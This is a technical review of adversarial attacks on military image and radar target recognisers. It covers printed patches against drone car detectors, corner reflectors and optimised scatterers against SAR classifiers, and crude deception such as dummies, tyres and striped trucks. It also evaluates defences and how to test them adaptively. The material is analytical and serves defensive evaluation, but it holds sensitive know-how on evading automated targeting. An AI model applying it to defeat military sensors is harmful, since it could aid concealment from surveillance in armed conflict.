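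Height matters because it determines how many pixels cover the patch. For example, if a camera has a 70° field of view and its frames are 1,920 pixels wide, a patch one metre across covers about 46 pixels from 100 feet and 11 from 400 feet. A longer lens would restore the lost pixels, so 100 feet isn't a general limit. RAND estimates that hiding something from a distant aircraft would take patches at least the size of football fields, but that size also depends on the lens.

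In Zhang and colleagues' study, the attacker knew everything about the recogniser, but the attack failed because they could not control the camera's angle or scale.

### Patches on the roof and around the car

An earlier trial in Australia had better results from greater heights. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, attacked a YOLOv3 car detector from the tenth floor of a building, 40 m up, and from a drone at 60 m. They tried a patch on the car's roof, about 1.2 m by 0.8 m, and a set of three long strips on the ground around the car. With the strips, the attacker doesn't have to alter the car, which can drive into place between them.

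Their attacker had the detector's weights and hundreds of photographs of the same street and car park. They took the car park photographs from the same height as in the final test. The search varied the patch's size, rotation, brightness and contrast only within narrow limits. This attacker therefore knew, in effect, the scale and the viewing direction, which RAND's attacker did not. That may explain much of the difference between the trials, although the cameras, patches and detectors also differed.

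Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital part with the same kind of detector. Strips around the car lowered the detector's objectness score, its confidence that a box contains an object, by 85.51%, and the roof patch lowered it by 72.59%. Random patterns in the same places lowered it by 21% and 29%, respectively. The roof patch lowered mean average precision, the usual measure of detection accuracy, slightly more than the strips did, from 56.22% without patches to 5.98%, compared with 7.46% for the strips.

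The roof patch did better outdoors. Woo and Lee's outdoor figures exactly match those of Du and colleagues, including the number of video frames, and Woo and Lee cite the earlier paper in their table, so the two papers report the same outdoor trial. For parked cars, the average scores fell as follows.

| Car and setting | Roof patch | Strips around the car |
|---|---|---|
| Grey car, street, sun | 75% | 57% |
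| White car, street, sun | 72% | 25% |
| Grey car, car park, sun | 49% | No test |
| White car, car park, sun | 25% | No test |
| Blue car, car park, shade | 79% | No test |

Woo and Lee suggest that the strips lose more outdoors because they depend on their exact position relative to the car, which changes with the viewpoint and with small errors in laying them out. A roof patch stays aligned with the car as the car moves. This explanation is plausible, but only two rows compare the designs directly.

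A roof patch lowered the same white car's score by 72% in the street and 25% in the car park, so the setting mattered as much as the design. Light mattered less in the street, where the roof patch lowered the grey car's score by 75% in both sun and shade, and the white car's by 72% in sun and 80% in shade.

The trial also lacks an outdoor test of random patterns. In Du and colleagues' digital tests, a random roof patch lowered scores in the car park by 51%, a larger drop than the designed patch caused outdoors on either the white car or the grey one. Some of the outdoor effect may therefore come from covering part of the roof with any busy pattern. A lower score also doesn't always hide the car. If a detector accepts scores above 0.5, a car whose score falls by 25%, from 0.9 to about 0.68, is still detected.

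Whether preparing for unknown weather helps the attacker depends on which measure matters to them. Both papers conclude that it doesn't help. Patches designed on images with artificial rain, fog, snow and changes of brightness lowered the objectness score by less than patches designed without these effects. But in all six of Woo and Lee's comparisons of detection accuracy, the patches prepared for weather lowered the detector's accuracy by more.

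### What carries over to radar

| Sensor | What the attacker adds | Main unknown in the tests | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | Reflectors around a vehicle | Viewing angle | Simulation on recorded images |
| Short-range pulse radar | Radio noise on top of an echo | Timing, and with it phase | Noise added to recorded echoes |
| Radar that identifies jamming | Small changes to the jammer's own signal | The recogniser's design | Simulation |
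| Camera on a moving drone | Printed patches | Scale and angle | Outdoors |
| Camera over a known scene | Printed patches | Placement and surroundings | Outdoors |

Whether an attacker knows the scale depends on how the camera is mounted as well as on the type of sensor. The main experiments in *ARMOR* (2026), a study of defences for overhead car detectors, use a stationary traffic camera. Someone who drives under such a camera every day can estimate its height and direction, but an attacker on the ground can't do this for a drone that hasn't arrived yet.

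RAND's 100-foot limit has no direct counterpart in SAR. A camera with a fixed lens captures less detail as it moves away, but a SAR satellite hundreds of kilometres up can in principle match the resolution of an aircraft 5 km away. Distance weakens the echoes from a reflector and from the vehicle beside it about equally, so the reflector stands out just as much. Zhang and colleagues make a similar contrast, noting that a reflector one foot wide can be bright enough to obscure nearby objects. A radar with coarser resolution than the attacker expected could spoil a SAR attack in the same way that distance spoils an attack on a camera. A truck 7 m long covers about 23 pixels at 30 cm per pixel but only seven at one metre.

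Lighting isn't an unknown for the radar attacker either, because a radar supplies its own illumination. The attacker must instead account for phase, which an ordinary camera doesn't record. A printed patch seen from 30° to one side looks 13% narrower, but its colours and shapes are still visible. Fine detail in a SAR image can change completely within two degrees of viewing angle. Success with printed patches is therefore weak evidence that an equally detailed radar pattern would still work outdoors. A corner reflector is more like a printed patch, because it also keeps its main feature over a range of angles.

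The reversal between the strips and the roof patch is more directly relevant. The strips reduced scores more than the patch in the digital tests of both papers but did worse in both direct comparisons outdoors. No radar study has checked whether a ranking from simulation holds in the field, so the ranking of simulated SAR attacks could also change there. The camera result hints that objects fixed to the vehicle would lose less of their effect in the field than objects beside it. But a plate on the hull can bounce radar waves off the hull in ways that the simulations leave out, so this could easily be wrong for radar.

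Video also helps the camera's operator because it gives the recogniser many chances to find the vehicle. A drone's camera running at 30 frames a second provides 1,800 a minute, whereas an attacker who prepares for one satellite image has to fool the recogniser only once. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if a patch fooled the detector in 99% of frames, the detector would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This assumes that the patch's failures are evenly spread, but they would probably cluster when the drone reached an angle at which the patch worked poorly. A radar that classifies range profiles can likewise collect many of them in a second.

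## Would an attacker with little knowledge do better with ordinary deception?

The attackers described so far all tried to fool software, and most needed a copy of it or a substitute model. A truck's owner with neither could still hide the truck in a steel barn, park a dummy truck in the next field or jam the radar. These methods require no knowledge of the recogniser and can also fool people. Sceptics conclude that real attackers would rarely bother with adversarial examples.

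### The knocked-over stop sign

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argue that security researchers should start from a real system and ask what someone trying to defeat it would do. In one of their examples, an attacker wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign. The attacker could design a subtle pattern for the sign, but that takes expertise, and the pattern may not work on the cars' real software or in different light. Knocking the sign over requires no special skill and works from every angle. The cars' designers have to allow for missing signs anyway, because the wind sometimes blows signs down.

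Crude methods look even better when a person may check the software's output, because they can fool the person too. Patterned glasses might fool a face-recognition gate, but a good prosthetic mask would also fool the guard beside it. A driver who gets a traffic camera to misread a number plate gains little if someone then looks at the photograph, whereas mud on the plate hides the number from both the software and the person.

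Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real case in which an attacker would have to keep the change too small for anyone to notice, and found none. A truck's owner doesn't have to, because the truck must still drive but can look as odd as the owner likes. To show how much this freedom matters, Gilmer and colleagues tested a recogniser of handwritten digits that had the best available defence against small changes. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle, and half the time six tries or fewer were enough to cause an error. They needed no access to the recogniser's weights, design or training data, but they did see its answer after each try, which a truck's owner can't do.

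They mainly criticised research on defences against tiny changes, so the criticism only partly applies to reflectors, which add an obvious bright spot. But the reflector studies still assume that an attacker would rather change the truck's label than hide the truck. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees with part of the paper. He thinks the number of errors a system makes matters less for security than whether an attacker can easily find and repeat them, and whether other models share them. If he is right, a reliable flaw in a recogniser could be worth exploiting even when cruder methods exist.

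Zhang and colleagues at RAND compared crude and optimised attacks on speech software. A program for identifying Mandarin speakers was right 82% of the time on clean recordings. Its accuracy fell to 70% under an optimised attack that added faint static, to 56% with ordinary static, and to 32% with a reduced sampling rate. The optimised attack was at a disadvantage because it was designed for a different kind of program, one that transcribes speech. The test shows that crude methods can work well, but not that they beat an attack designed for the program being attacked.

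### RAND's reflector experiment

The same team tested corner reflectors on a SAR detector. They used scenes made by pasting MSTAR vehicles onto radar images of larger areas, and trained a RetinaNet network to find each vehicle and identify its type. They then simulated the echo of a reflector one foot wide and added it to the middle of the vehicles.

Their measure was mean average precision (mAP), the kind of score also used for the ship-hiding attack. The calculation for one vehicle type ranks the detector's boxes from most to least confident. A box is correct if it has the right name and overlaps the vehicle closely enough. Each correct box is given the share of boxes up to and including it that are correct. The score is the sum of these shares divided by the number of real vehicles.

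Suppose a scene contains two T-72 tanks. The detector's first and third boxes are correct, and its second is a false alarm. The shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 83%. If the detector had missed the second tank, the average precision would be 50%. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all the vehicle types.

| Test images | Detector | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| No reflectors | Original | 57% |
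| Reflectors in the middle of vehicles | Original | 32% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | Original | 57% |
| Reflectors in the middle of vehicles | Retrained with such reflectors | 56% |

The starting score of 57% is lower than the 99% accuracy that networks reach on MSTAR, at least partly because finding a vehicle in a wide scene is harder than identifying one in the middle of a small image.

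The drop to 32% required no knowledge of the detector, since the reflector was simply placed in the middle of the vehicle. The drop is therefore better evidence for crude deception than for adversarial attacks. It doesn't show that the reflectors hid the vehicles, because mAP also falls when a detector misplaces a box or mislabels a vehicle. The reflectors may also have been too bright, because Zhang and colleagues simulated a Ku-band radar, which has a shorter wavelength than the radar that recorded MSTAR. The same reflector has a radar cross-section 1.6 to 3.5 times as large in the Ku band.

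Random placement had no effect, but most random positions in a wide scene are nowhere near a vehicle. The team also searched for the best positions for three reflectors on a few images, and clustering them near one vehicle was most effective. They gave no score for this, so the experiment doesn't show how much an attacker would gain from knowing the detector.

Retraining brought the score back to 56% on vehicles that still had the reflector in the middle. The detector may have learned to recognise vehicles despite the bright spot, or to treat the spot as a sign of a vehicle. If it relies on the spot, reflectors on empty ground would become cheap decoys. Zhang and colleagues report no test of the retrained detector with reflectors on empty ground, elsewhere on the vehicle, or absent altogether.

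They conclude that reflectors are a poor way to hide a vehicle, even when they lower the detector's score. Bright spots in SAR images usually come from man-made objects, and simple software can find these spots without AI. An operator who notices one can check it with a camera.

### What the alternatives require

Ordinary deception also requires knowledge, but more of the radar than of the recogniser. A transmitter that sends back altered copies of the radar's pulses can put noise or false objects anywhere in the image. This exploits the way SAR forms an image, so it works on people as well as software, and Zhang and colleagues therefore see no reason for someone with such a transmitter to add only subtle noise that fools software. But the attacker must track the radar very accurately, which rules out this method for someone who knows little about the sensor.

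Transmitting plain noise takes less precision than creating a convincing false object, but it leaves an obvious mark and can reveal the transmitter's position. The trade publisher Mönch reports that radars in Ukraine left discoloured strips on images from the Sentinel radar satellites. Researchers have used these strips to look for active radars. Nothing suggests that the radars' operators meant to jam the satellites.

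Other methods need no transmitter. *Antiradar Camouflage*, a Soviet handbook by Stepanov, covers absorbent coatings, cover from terrain and several kinds of reflector. It dates from a time when people read the radar screens. Zhang and colleagues judge absorbent paint too costly for most ground vehicles. They find it somewhat plausible that power lines could obscure a small stationary object, but only from certain angles.

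Dummies can fool people. The War Zone's *Ukraine's Air Defense Decoys Keep Getting Better* describes a dummy Ukrainian jet so convincing that pro-Russian channels celebrated when a drone destroyed it. Dummies are useful even if the real vehicle is in plain sight. If an enemy with one missile can't tell a truck from four dummies, the missile has an 80% chance of hitting a dummy. The Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues for "good enough" decoys, even against weapons that recognise targets automatically.

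For radar, though, a dummy has to return the right echoes. ICEYE's *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys* describes a June 2026 trial that included metal decoys built to mimic the echoes of real equipment. ICEYE used the data to improve its ATR software. The company, which has a commercial interest in the result, doesn't say how many decoys fooled its software or analysts.

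| Method | Knowledge of the recogniser | Knowledge of the radar | If a person checks the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel barn | None | None | The vehicle stays hidden |
| Dummy vehicle | None | How the real vehicle looks to it | A good dummy can fool them |
| Transmitter | None | Signal and exact position | False objects can fool them, but noise is obvious |
| Reflector in the middle of the vehicle | None | Rough direction | The bright spot may draw attention |
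| Optimised reflectors | A copy or a surrogate | Full specifications | The bright spots may draw attention |

### Why fool the software at all?

In simulation, Lemeire and colleagues fooled their recogniser 69.1% of the time with reflectors in optimised positions and 7.4% of the time with randomly placed ones. An attacker who can't calculate the positions would have a success rate closer to 7.4%.

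A wrong label may also draw less notice than a vehicle that disappears. In RAND's scenario, if the software labels a missile launcher as a lorry, perhaps nobody looks at the image or sees the bright spot. A launcher that vanishes from where it stood yesterday could prompt questions. However, a wrong label has this advantage only if it is for something unremarkable, and in the usual attack any wrong label counts as success.

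Zhang and colleagues assume that people can check only a small share of the images, but also that bright reflectors will attract these people's attention. Both could be true if software searches the images for bright spots. It would also pick up sheds, fences and cars, which are bright for much the same reasons as a reflector, so a reflector would stand out in an empty desert but much less in a village.

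Ordinary deception looks like the better choice for an attacker who has neither the recogniser nor suitable images. A reflector placed without calculation may not change the label and makes the vehicle more conspicuous, while hiding the vehicle in a barn works whatever software the enemy uses. The choice is less clear for an attacker who has the recogniser, because none of these studies tests nets, dummies and optimised reflectors against the same recogniser. Combining these methods isn't simple either, because a net would change the image the attacker used to position the reflectors.

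### Does the defender ever find out?

RAND's detector recovered because the people retraining it knew about the attack and had examples of it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix would take days to weeks and installing it only hours. But they say the time needed to notice an attack varies widely, because it depends on luck and on how often people spot-check. An attack that hides something is especially hard to notice. Decoys produce false alarms, which give the defender examples to train on once someone has identified them as decoys.

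Suppose analysts check 1% of the images in which the software found nothing important, and a hidden launcher appears in three such images a day. After 23 days, there would be an even chance that an analyst had checked one of the launcher images, and the analyst would still have to recognise the launcher. If 20 launchers were hidden the same way, it would take little more than a day to reach an even chance. Retraining therefore works much better against a widespread trick than against one that an attacker saves for a few valuable vehicles.

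Gilmer and colleagues add that it matters who moves first. If an attacker keeps using one fixed method, the defender can collect examples and train the recogniser on them. An attacker who recalculates the attack for each new version is harder to train against, but needs a copy of each version or a good surrogate. An attacker without either can still switch to a different crude trick.

### Reflectors, tyres and stripes in Ukraine

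The clearest wartime use of radar reflectors had no known connection with machine learning. In July 2022, satellite radar data showed what looked like a pontoon bridge beside a damaged rail bridge near Kherson, but ordinary satellite photographs showed none. The War Zone's *Russia Is Building ‘Ghost Bridges’ With Radar Reflectors In Ukraine* reported that Russian forces had set out pyramid-shaped reflectors beside the rail bridge and a nearby road bridge. They had earlier placed barges carrying similar reflectors alongside the Kerch bridge to Crimea.

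A camera exposed the false bridge, much as Zhang and colleagues would expect. It is unclear whom Russia wanted to fool. The rockets that had hit the Kherson bridges don't use radar guidance, and according to The War Zone, Russia most likely feared an unconventional use of radar-guided anti-ship missiles.

Reported attempts to fool image-recognition software all involve cameras and infrared sensors. From 2023, Russian forces covered parked bombers with tyres. In The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, says that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. She warns that if retraining a model takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. This is an American official's account of a Russian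 tactic, and a missile seeker that compares a target with stored images doesn't necessarily use machine learning.

Russia has also painted fake aircraft on its airfields. In RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields* (2024), the airpower analyst Justin Bronk says the aim was probably to draw away drones that use simple cameras to recognise aircraft shapes.

*Zebra Trucks* (Chapple, June 2026) describes the most recent case, striped Russian trucks. The claim that the stripes are meant to confuse AI-assisted drones comes from Russian military Telegram channels, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that a striped truck no longer looks like the images used to train the classifier. He expects any one pattern to work only briefly,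 because the drones' makers can retrain the classifier on thousands of striped vehicles.

The stripes may not work at all. A Russian military channel quoted in Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) doubted that they would affect current drones. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) notes that their effect also depends on whether the drone combines its camera with a thermal one, which might detect the truck's heat despite the paint.

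None of these reports shows that anyone used a recogniser or a surrogate to design the pattern. The tyres and stripes seem to be ordinary deception, since making a vehicle look unfamiliar takes no knowledge of the software's weights or training images. Calculated attacks have also had little time to appear. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) still described only limited AI features in new drones. If someone did use a calculated attack, outsiders might not realise it, because they would see only oddly placed metal or paint.

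## Which defences survive an attacker who knows about them?

A defender can prepare for attacks by hiding details of the recogniser, training it on simulated attacks or observing the target again. Attackers who learn of these defences can prepare for them too.

Cryptographers have long planned for attackers who know how a defence works. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, as long as the key stays secret. Many people have to know the design, so it is hard to keep secret, and replacing it after a leak takes much longer than replacing a key. In a good cipher, a nearly correct key is also useless to an attacker.

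### Defences that depend on secrecy

The owner of a recogniser can hide and replace its weights, as with a key, but a nearly correct copy is still useful to an attacker. In RAND's experiment with photographs, an attacker who had to guess both the architecture and the training data still achieved 55 of the 65 percentage points that the real weights allowed.

Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested "shelved models", a way to replace a model whose weights have been stolen. The defender splits the training images into several parts, trains a separate model on each, uses one and keeps the rest in reserve. If there is credible evidence that someone has stolen the weights, the defender switches to a spare. An attack designed on the stolen model then works only if it transfers to the spare.

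The drawback is that each model learns from fewer images. Against an attacker with neither the weights nor the data, a model trained on all the images kept 18% accuracy, while models trained on a third of them kept 10% to 12%. If someone stole the weights of the full model, its accuracy under attack would fall to 8%. Taking 11% for the shelved models, the defender comes out ahead only if the chance of theft is above 70%:

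18 × (1 − 0.7) + 8 × 0.7 = 11.

Even that assumes the defender notices every theft. Zhang and colleagues suggest shelving only where a white-box attack is very likely.

Training every spare on all the images might work better. The stolen model would resemble its replacement more closely, but an attacker who had the right data and architecture cut the accuracy of RAND's recogniser to 10%, and the shelved models kept about the same. Until a theft, the defender would have the stronger model.

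The RAND team also tried shuffling each image's pixels in a fixed, secret order and training the recogniser on the shuffled images. This made attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model. But it also reduced the recogniser's accuracy by 20%, because convolutional networks look for patterns among neighbouring pixels, which shuffling separates.

The secret order is a better key than the weights. The number of possible orders for the 1,024 pixels of a small photograph has more than 2,600 digits, so nobody will guess the right one. But changing the order takes more work than changing a cipher key, because the defender has to retrain the network from scratch.

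Shuffling the pixels gives no protection once the attacker knows the order. The attacker designs a change for the shuffled image and then moves each pixel of the change back to its original place. This doesn't make the change to any pixel larger, so the attack stays within the same limit, while the defender still loses accuracy from the shuffling. An attacker who captures the whole system doesn't need to find the order, since searches like the one in SAIPAS use only the output scores. Zhang and colleagues leave attacks by someone who knows about these defences to future work.

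Keeping training data secret seems to protect radar better than it protected RAND's photographs. In the 2024 tests by Peng and colleagues, attackers with only simulated images did about half as well as those with real ones. The real images are therefore worth guarding, but attackers can recover part of the loss with a better surrogate model, and a determined attacker could collect images with another radar.

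### Training on simulated attacks

Adversarial training makes no attempt to hide anything. At each step, the defender attacks the current version of the network and then adjusts its weights to label the attacked images correctly. For the scatterers in SMGAA, the defender looks for the weights that minimise

the average, over training images x, of the largest L( F( x + I(Θ) ), y ) that any allowed Θ can produce.

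As before, I(Θ) is the simulated image of the scatterers and L is the loss. The attacker maximises L, so the network trains against an opponent who knows its weights.

Peng and colleagues did this in 2022 with AConvNet, a small network designed for SAR. They added three scatterers to every training image. To save time, they used a weaker version of their attack, with one starting guess and 20 rounds instead of 100 guesses and 90 rounds. They trained a second copy on images altered by projected gradient descent, the usual digital attack. The table gives each network's accuracy.

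| Attack | Ordinary training | Trained on scatterers | Trained on digital attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One scatterer | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Two scatterers | 17.6% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
| Three scatterers | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| Projected gradient descent | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

Training on scatterers raised accuracy against them by an average of 41 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one point. It is the best-supported defence here, although three scatterers still fooled the network more than half the time. When they did, the network's average confidence in the wrong label was 80.7%, down from 91.0% but still high enough to mislead an operator.

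Peng and colleagues probably calculated the attacks in the table separately for each trained network. If they had reused attacks made for the original network, it would be odd for the digital attack to do so much more damage to the network trained on scatterers. So the 46.3% appears to hold against an attacker who knows the retrained weights.

Digital training barely helped against scatterers because it covers a different set of changes. It let each pixel change by at most 4 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. Over an image of 88 by 88 pixels, the square root of the summed squared changes can then reach at most 88 × 4/255, or about 1.4. By the same measure, one scatterer changed an image by 2.9 on average, about twice that limit, and three changed it by 3.6.

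The protection doesn't carry over in the other direction either. Training on scatterers cut accuracy under the digital attack from 41.9% to 13.4%. This may be because the network learned to rely less on bright spots and more on fainter detail, which the digital attack can alter easily.

This makes a single robustness score hard to interpret. *ARMOR*, a 2026 training scheme for SAR recognisers (unrelated to the traffic-camera study of the same name), defines robustness as accuracy under projected gradient descent. The digitally trained AConvNet scores 86.5% by that definition, but three scatterers reduce its accuracy to 10.9%.

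Training on scatterers has the same limitation, because the network learns to resist only the kinds of scatterer the simulator can produce. SMGAA caps each scatterer's brightness and ignores interference with the vehicle's own echo. The network may therefore train on some spots that no radar would record and miss others that real reflectors produce. One way to check would be to train on SMGAA's scatterers and test on the reflectors from SAIPAS, whose echoes come from a different simulator.

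### Looking again from another direction

An attacker who knows the radar will look more than once may still be unable to prevent it. A second look from another direction should work well against someone like Alice, who prepared for one known direction. A corner reflector is bright from only about a quarter of the compass, so a radar outside that sector would see the truck almost as if the reflector weren't there.

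Bob, who prepared for every direction, is a harder case. The four reflectors that Lemeire and colleagues simulated fooled the recogniser in 69.1% of single views. If three views were independent, the chance of fooling all of them would be

0.691 × 0.691 × 0.691 = 0.33, or 33%.

But the views aren't independent, because the same reflectors stand beside the same vehicle in each one. Given only the 69.1% success rate per view, the chance of fooling all three could be anywhere from 7% to 69%. The upper limit applies if the attack always succeeds or fails in all three views together. If it never fails in two views at once, the three failure rates of 30.9% add up to 92.7%, which leaves the lower limit of 7%.

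Differences between vehicles raise the chance that the reflectors fool the recogniser in all three views. Suppose they fool it in 95% of views for half the vehicles and 43.2% for the other half, so the average is still 69.1%. Even if the views of each vehicle were independent, the reflectors would fool the recogniser in all three views 86% of the time for the first half and 8% for the second, or 47% overall.

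A defender with a choice of passes should also prefer directions that are far apart. Two views 5° apart usually show the same reflector and a similar image of the vehicle, so they will often fail together. Views 120° apart each show a different reflector, so their failures should be closer to independent.

The defender also has to decide how to combine the answers. A majority vote would make things worse here. With independent views, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is

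3 × 0.691² × 0.309 + 0.691³ = 0.77, or 77%,

compared with 69.1% for a single view. Voting helps only if the attack fools fewer than half the views.

Treating disagreement as a warning would be better. The attacker would then have to fool every view into giving the same wrong label, a much harder task than the one SAIPAS addresses. But ordinary mistakes also cause disagreement. If a recogniser is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, about 3% of untouched vehicles would set off the warning. At 80% accuracy, which may be closer to performance in the field, almost half would.

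Published experiments on attacks against multi-view systems seem to use camera images and other non-radar data. *Adversarial Attacks for Multi-view Deep Models* (2020) targeted a network that combines several pictures of one object. Changing a single picture didn't fool it, but changing all of them, or the most informative ones, had some success. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (2023) describes earlier work in which a patch designed for a single-view detector did poorly against a multi-view one.

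An informed attacker designs for all the views together. In *One Noise to Rule Them All*, Ergezer, Duong and colleagues (2024) calculated one noise pattern for a set of pictures of an object and lowered the recogniser's confidence across many angles. SAIPAS already averages over views in a similar way. Against a recogniser that combines three views, the attacker could average over sets of three and choose reflector arrangements that fool the combined answer. Such arrangements might succeed more often than today's reflectors would.

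How a system combines views (different sets of data about the same object) can matter as much as having them. *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared methods for combining views. When one view was attacked, accuracy on the PIE data set ranged from 11% for one method to 89% for the paper's own. Every method got worse as more views were attacked.

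Video takes repeated looks to an extreme. Zhang and colleagues' estimate that a patch with a 99% success rate would still expose a vehicle every 3.3 seconds comes from 30 frames a second, 1% of which reveal the vehicle:

1 / (30 × 0.01) = 3.3 seconds.

If the patch's failures cluster, so that it fools the detector in either all or none of the frames within each second, the detector would find the vehicle once every 100 seconds on average. A truck travelling at 50 km/h would cover 1.4 km in that time, which would make it much harder to follow.

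### Adding other sensors

An attack that fools one look may not fool another from a different kind of sensor. Zhang and colleagues imagine a force that combines a camera, a SAR and a system that intercepts radio signals. A printed patch doesn't affect the radar, even if the attacker knows about the radar. The attacker would have to fool each sensor separately, perhaps with objects that interfere with one another. Ordinary concealment avoids this problem, since a steel barn blocks both the camera and the radar.

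As with views, the rule for combining sensors can reduce the benefit of having several. Suppose the attacker has fooled one of three sensors, and the other two each find the target 80% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote needs both of them, so it finds the target 64% of the time. A rule that accepts a detection from either one finds it 96% of the time but causes more false alarms.

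Sensors can also fail together without any attack. Zhang and colleagues recount the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, and by RAND's account two of the three failed to detect her correctly. The software also changed its classification of her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each change made it discard its record of her previous movements, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path.

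The RAND team therefore recommend keeping a continuous record of each object, whatever its current label, which should also help against attacks. If reflectors make a truck look like a tank in one image and a bulldozer in the next, software with such a record would detect that one object keeps changing class, whereas software that starts afresh with each image would report three different vehicles.

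Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models that combine camera and radar data, two that detect objects and three that estimate distances, by disturbing either the camera or the radar. They used generic disturbances, mostly blurring for the camera and missing, false or misplaced points for the radar, and did not optimise them against the models.

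Strong vertical blur on camera images lowered the detection score of CRN, the better of the two detectors, from 0.473 to 0.354. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered it only from 0.575 to 0.559 (the two tests had different starting scores). The camera figure may understate the damage because Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera's images. CRN's score levelled off at about 0.35 under several kinds of strong blur, perhaps because the cars' other cameras still worked.

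Much of the apparent robustness in the radar result comes from how little the models use the radar. The detectors typically find objects in the camera image first and keep only the radar points that match them. False radar points therefore do little harm, and correct ones can do little to make up for a blinded camera. An attacker who knows this would attack the camera. The test used driving data and sparse radar points, so a system that combines a camera with SAR images could easily differ in how much it relies on each sensor.

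### Testing with an informed attacker

Many defences look strong because the tester attacks the recogniser as if the defence weren't there. For example, a mild blur almost completely stopped Carlini and Wagner's digital attack, but an attacker who expected the blur could account for it by maximising L( F( blur(x + δ) ), y ). In an adaptive evaluation, the tester designs the attack with full knowledge of the defence.

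*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that still needs to be tested against an attacker who knows about it. A generative model takes one SAR image and its recorded viewing angle, and draws the same vehicle from ten other directions. The recogniser labels all ten pictures, and the most common label becomes the final answer. On 500 MSTAR images, the defence raised accuracy from 30.5% to 85.6% against three scatterers placed by the On-Target Scatterer Attack, and from 27.7% to over 90% against three placed by SMGAA.

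Brignac and colleagues calculated these attacks on the undefended recogniser and left attackers who know about the defence to future work. In their baseline results, adding very slight noise to clean images apparently raised accuracy from 90.0% to 99.5%. Noise that faint should hardly be able to raise accuracy that much, so the two figures may come from different set-ups.

Ten synthetic views are also much weaker evidence than ten real ones, because they all derive from the same attacked image. If a reflector makes a truck look enough like a tank, the generator may draw ten tanks. An informed attacker would search for scatterers that maximise

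the average, over random directions t, of L( F( G( x + I(Θ), t ) ), y ),

where G is the generator. This is expectation over transformation again, applied to the defender's random choices instead of the radar's position. It would take a lot of computing, but the attacker can do it long before the radar arrives.

The same question applies to systems that detect attacks. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) uses a Bayesian neural network, which gives each weight a range of plausible values instead of one. If the network's answer changes a lot as the weights vary, the system warns the operator. On MSTAR, it caught over 80% of attacked images with fewer than 20% false alarms. An attacker who knew about this check could look for scatterers that make the network give the same wrong answer as its weights vary.

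That false-alarm rate could be too high even against an attacker who didn't know about the detector. If 10 of 10,000 images contain an attack, the detector would catch about 8 and might raise nearly 2,000 false alarms, so only about one warning in 250 would be real.

A fair adaptive test tells the tester everything about the defence except what an operator could realistically keep secret, such as random numbers generated anew for each image. If the defence makes gradients useless, the tester should switch to a search that needs only the recogniser's output scores. The tester should also keep raising the attack's strength until the defence fails. If the recogniser still looks accurate when the attacker may replace the whole image, the attack isn't working properly, and the result is not evidence that the defence works.

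### What a test report should state

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Viewing angle | How closely the attacker knew azimuth and incidence, which views the attack was designed on, and whether the test used different ones |
| Sensor specifications | Which values the attacker knew, which ones the tester estimated, and how bright the added objects were relative to the vehicle |
| Data | Whether the attacker's images share vehicles, ground or individual pictures with the recogniser's training set |
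| Recogniser | Whether the attacker had the weights, the architecture, the preprocessing or only the scores |
| Defence | What the attacker knew about it, and how much accuracy it costs on clean images |
| Several looks | How often the attack fools all of them together, and the rule that combines the answers |

A report should also include the defended recogniser's results for random changes of the same size. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the defence stops calculated attacks or just copes better with clutter. Results for each vehicle type are more useful than one average, because a defence may protect nine types and leave the tenth exposed.

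Low fooling rates need a further check, because a network that ignores the vehicle may well resist changes to it but would recognise vehicles poorly against other backgrounds. *SRAW-Attack* argues that the scarcity of information in SAR images gives networks a form of "negative robustness", which leads them to rely too heavily on the background. Shaya's test, which blanks out the vehicle and measures how much accuracy remains, would reveal this reliance.

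Testers should publish their code as well. Zhang and colleagues reproduced many published attacks but not all of them, and suspect that the original researchers had picked their best examples. The same could happen with defences, since a defence looks better when it is tested against a weak attack.
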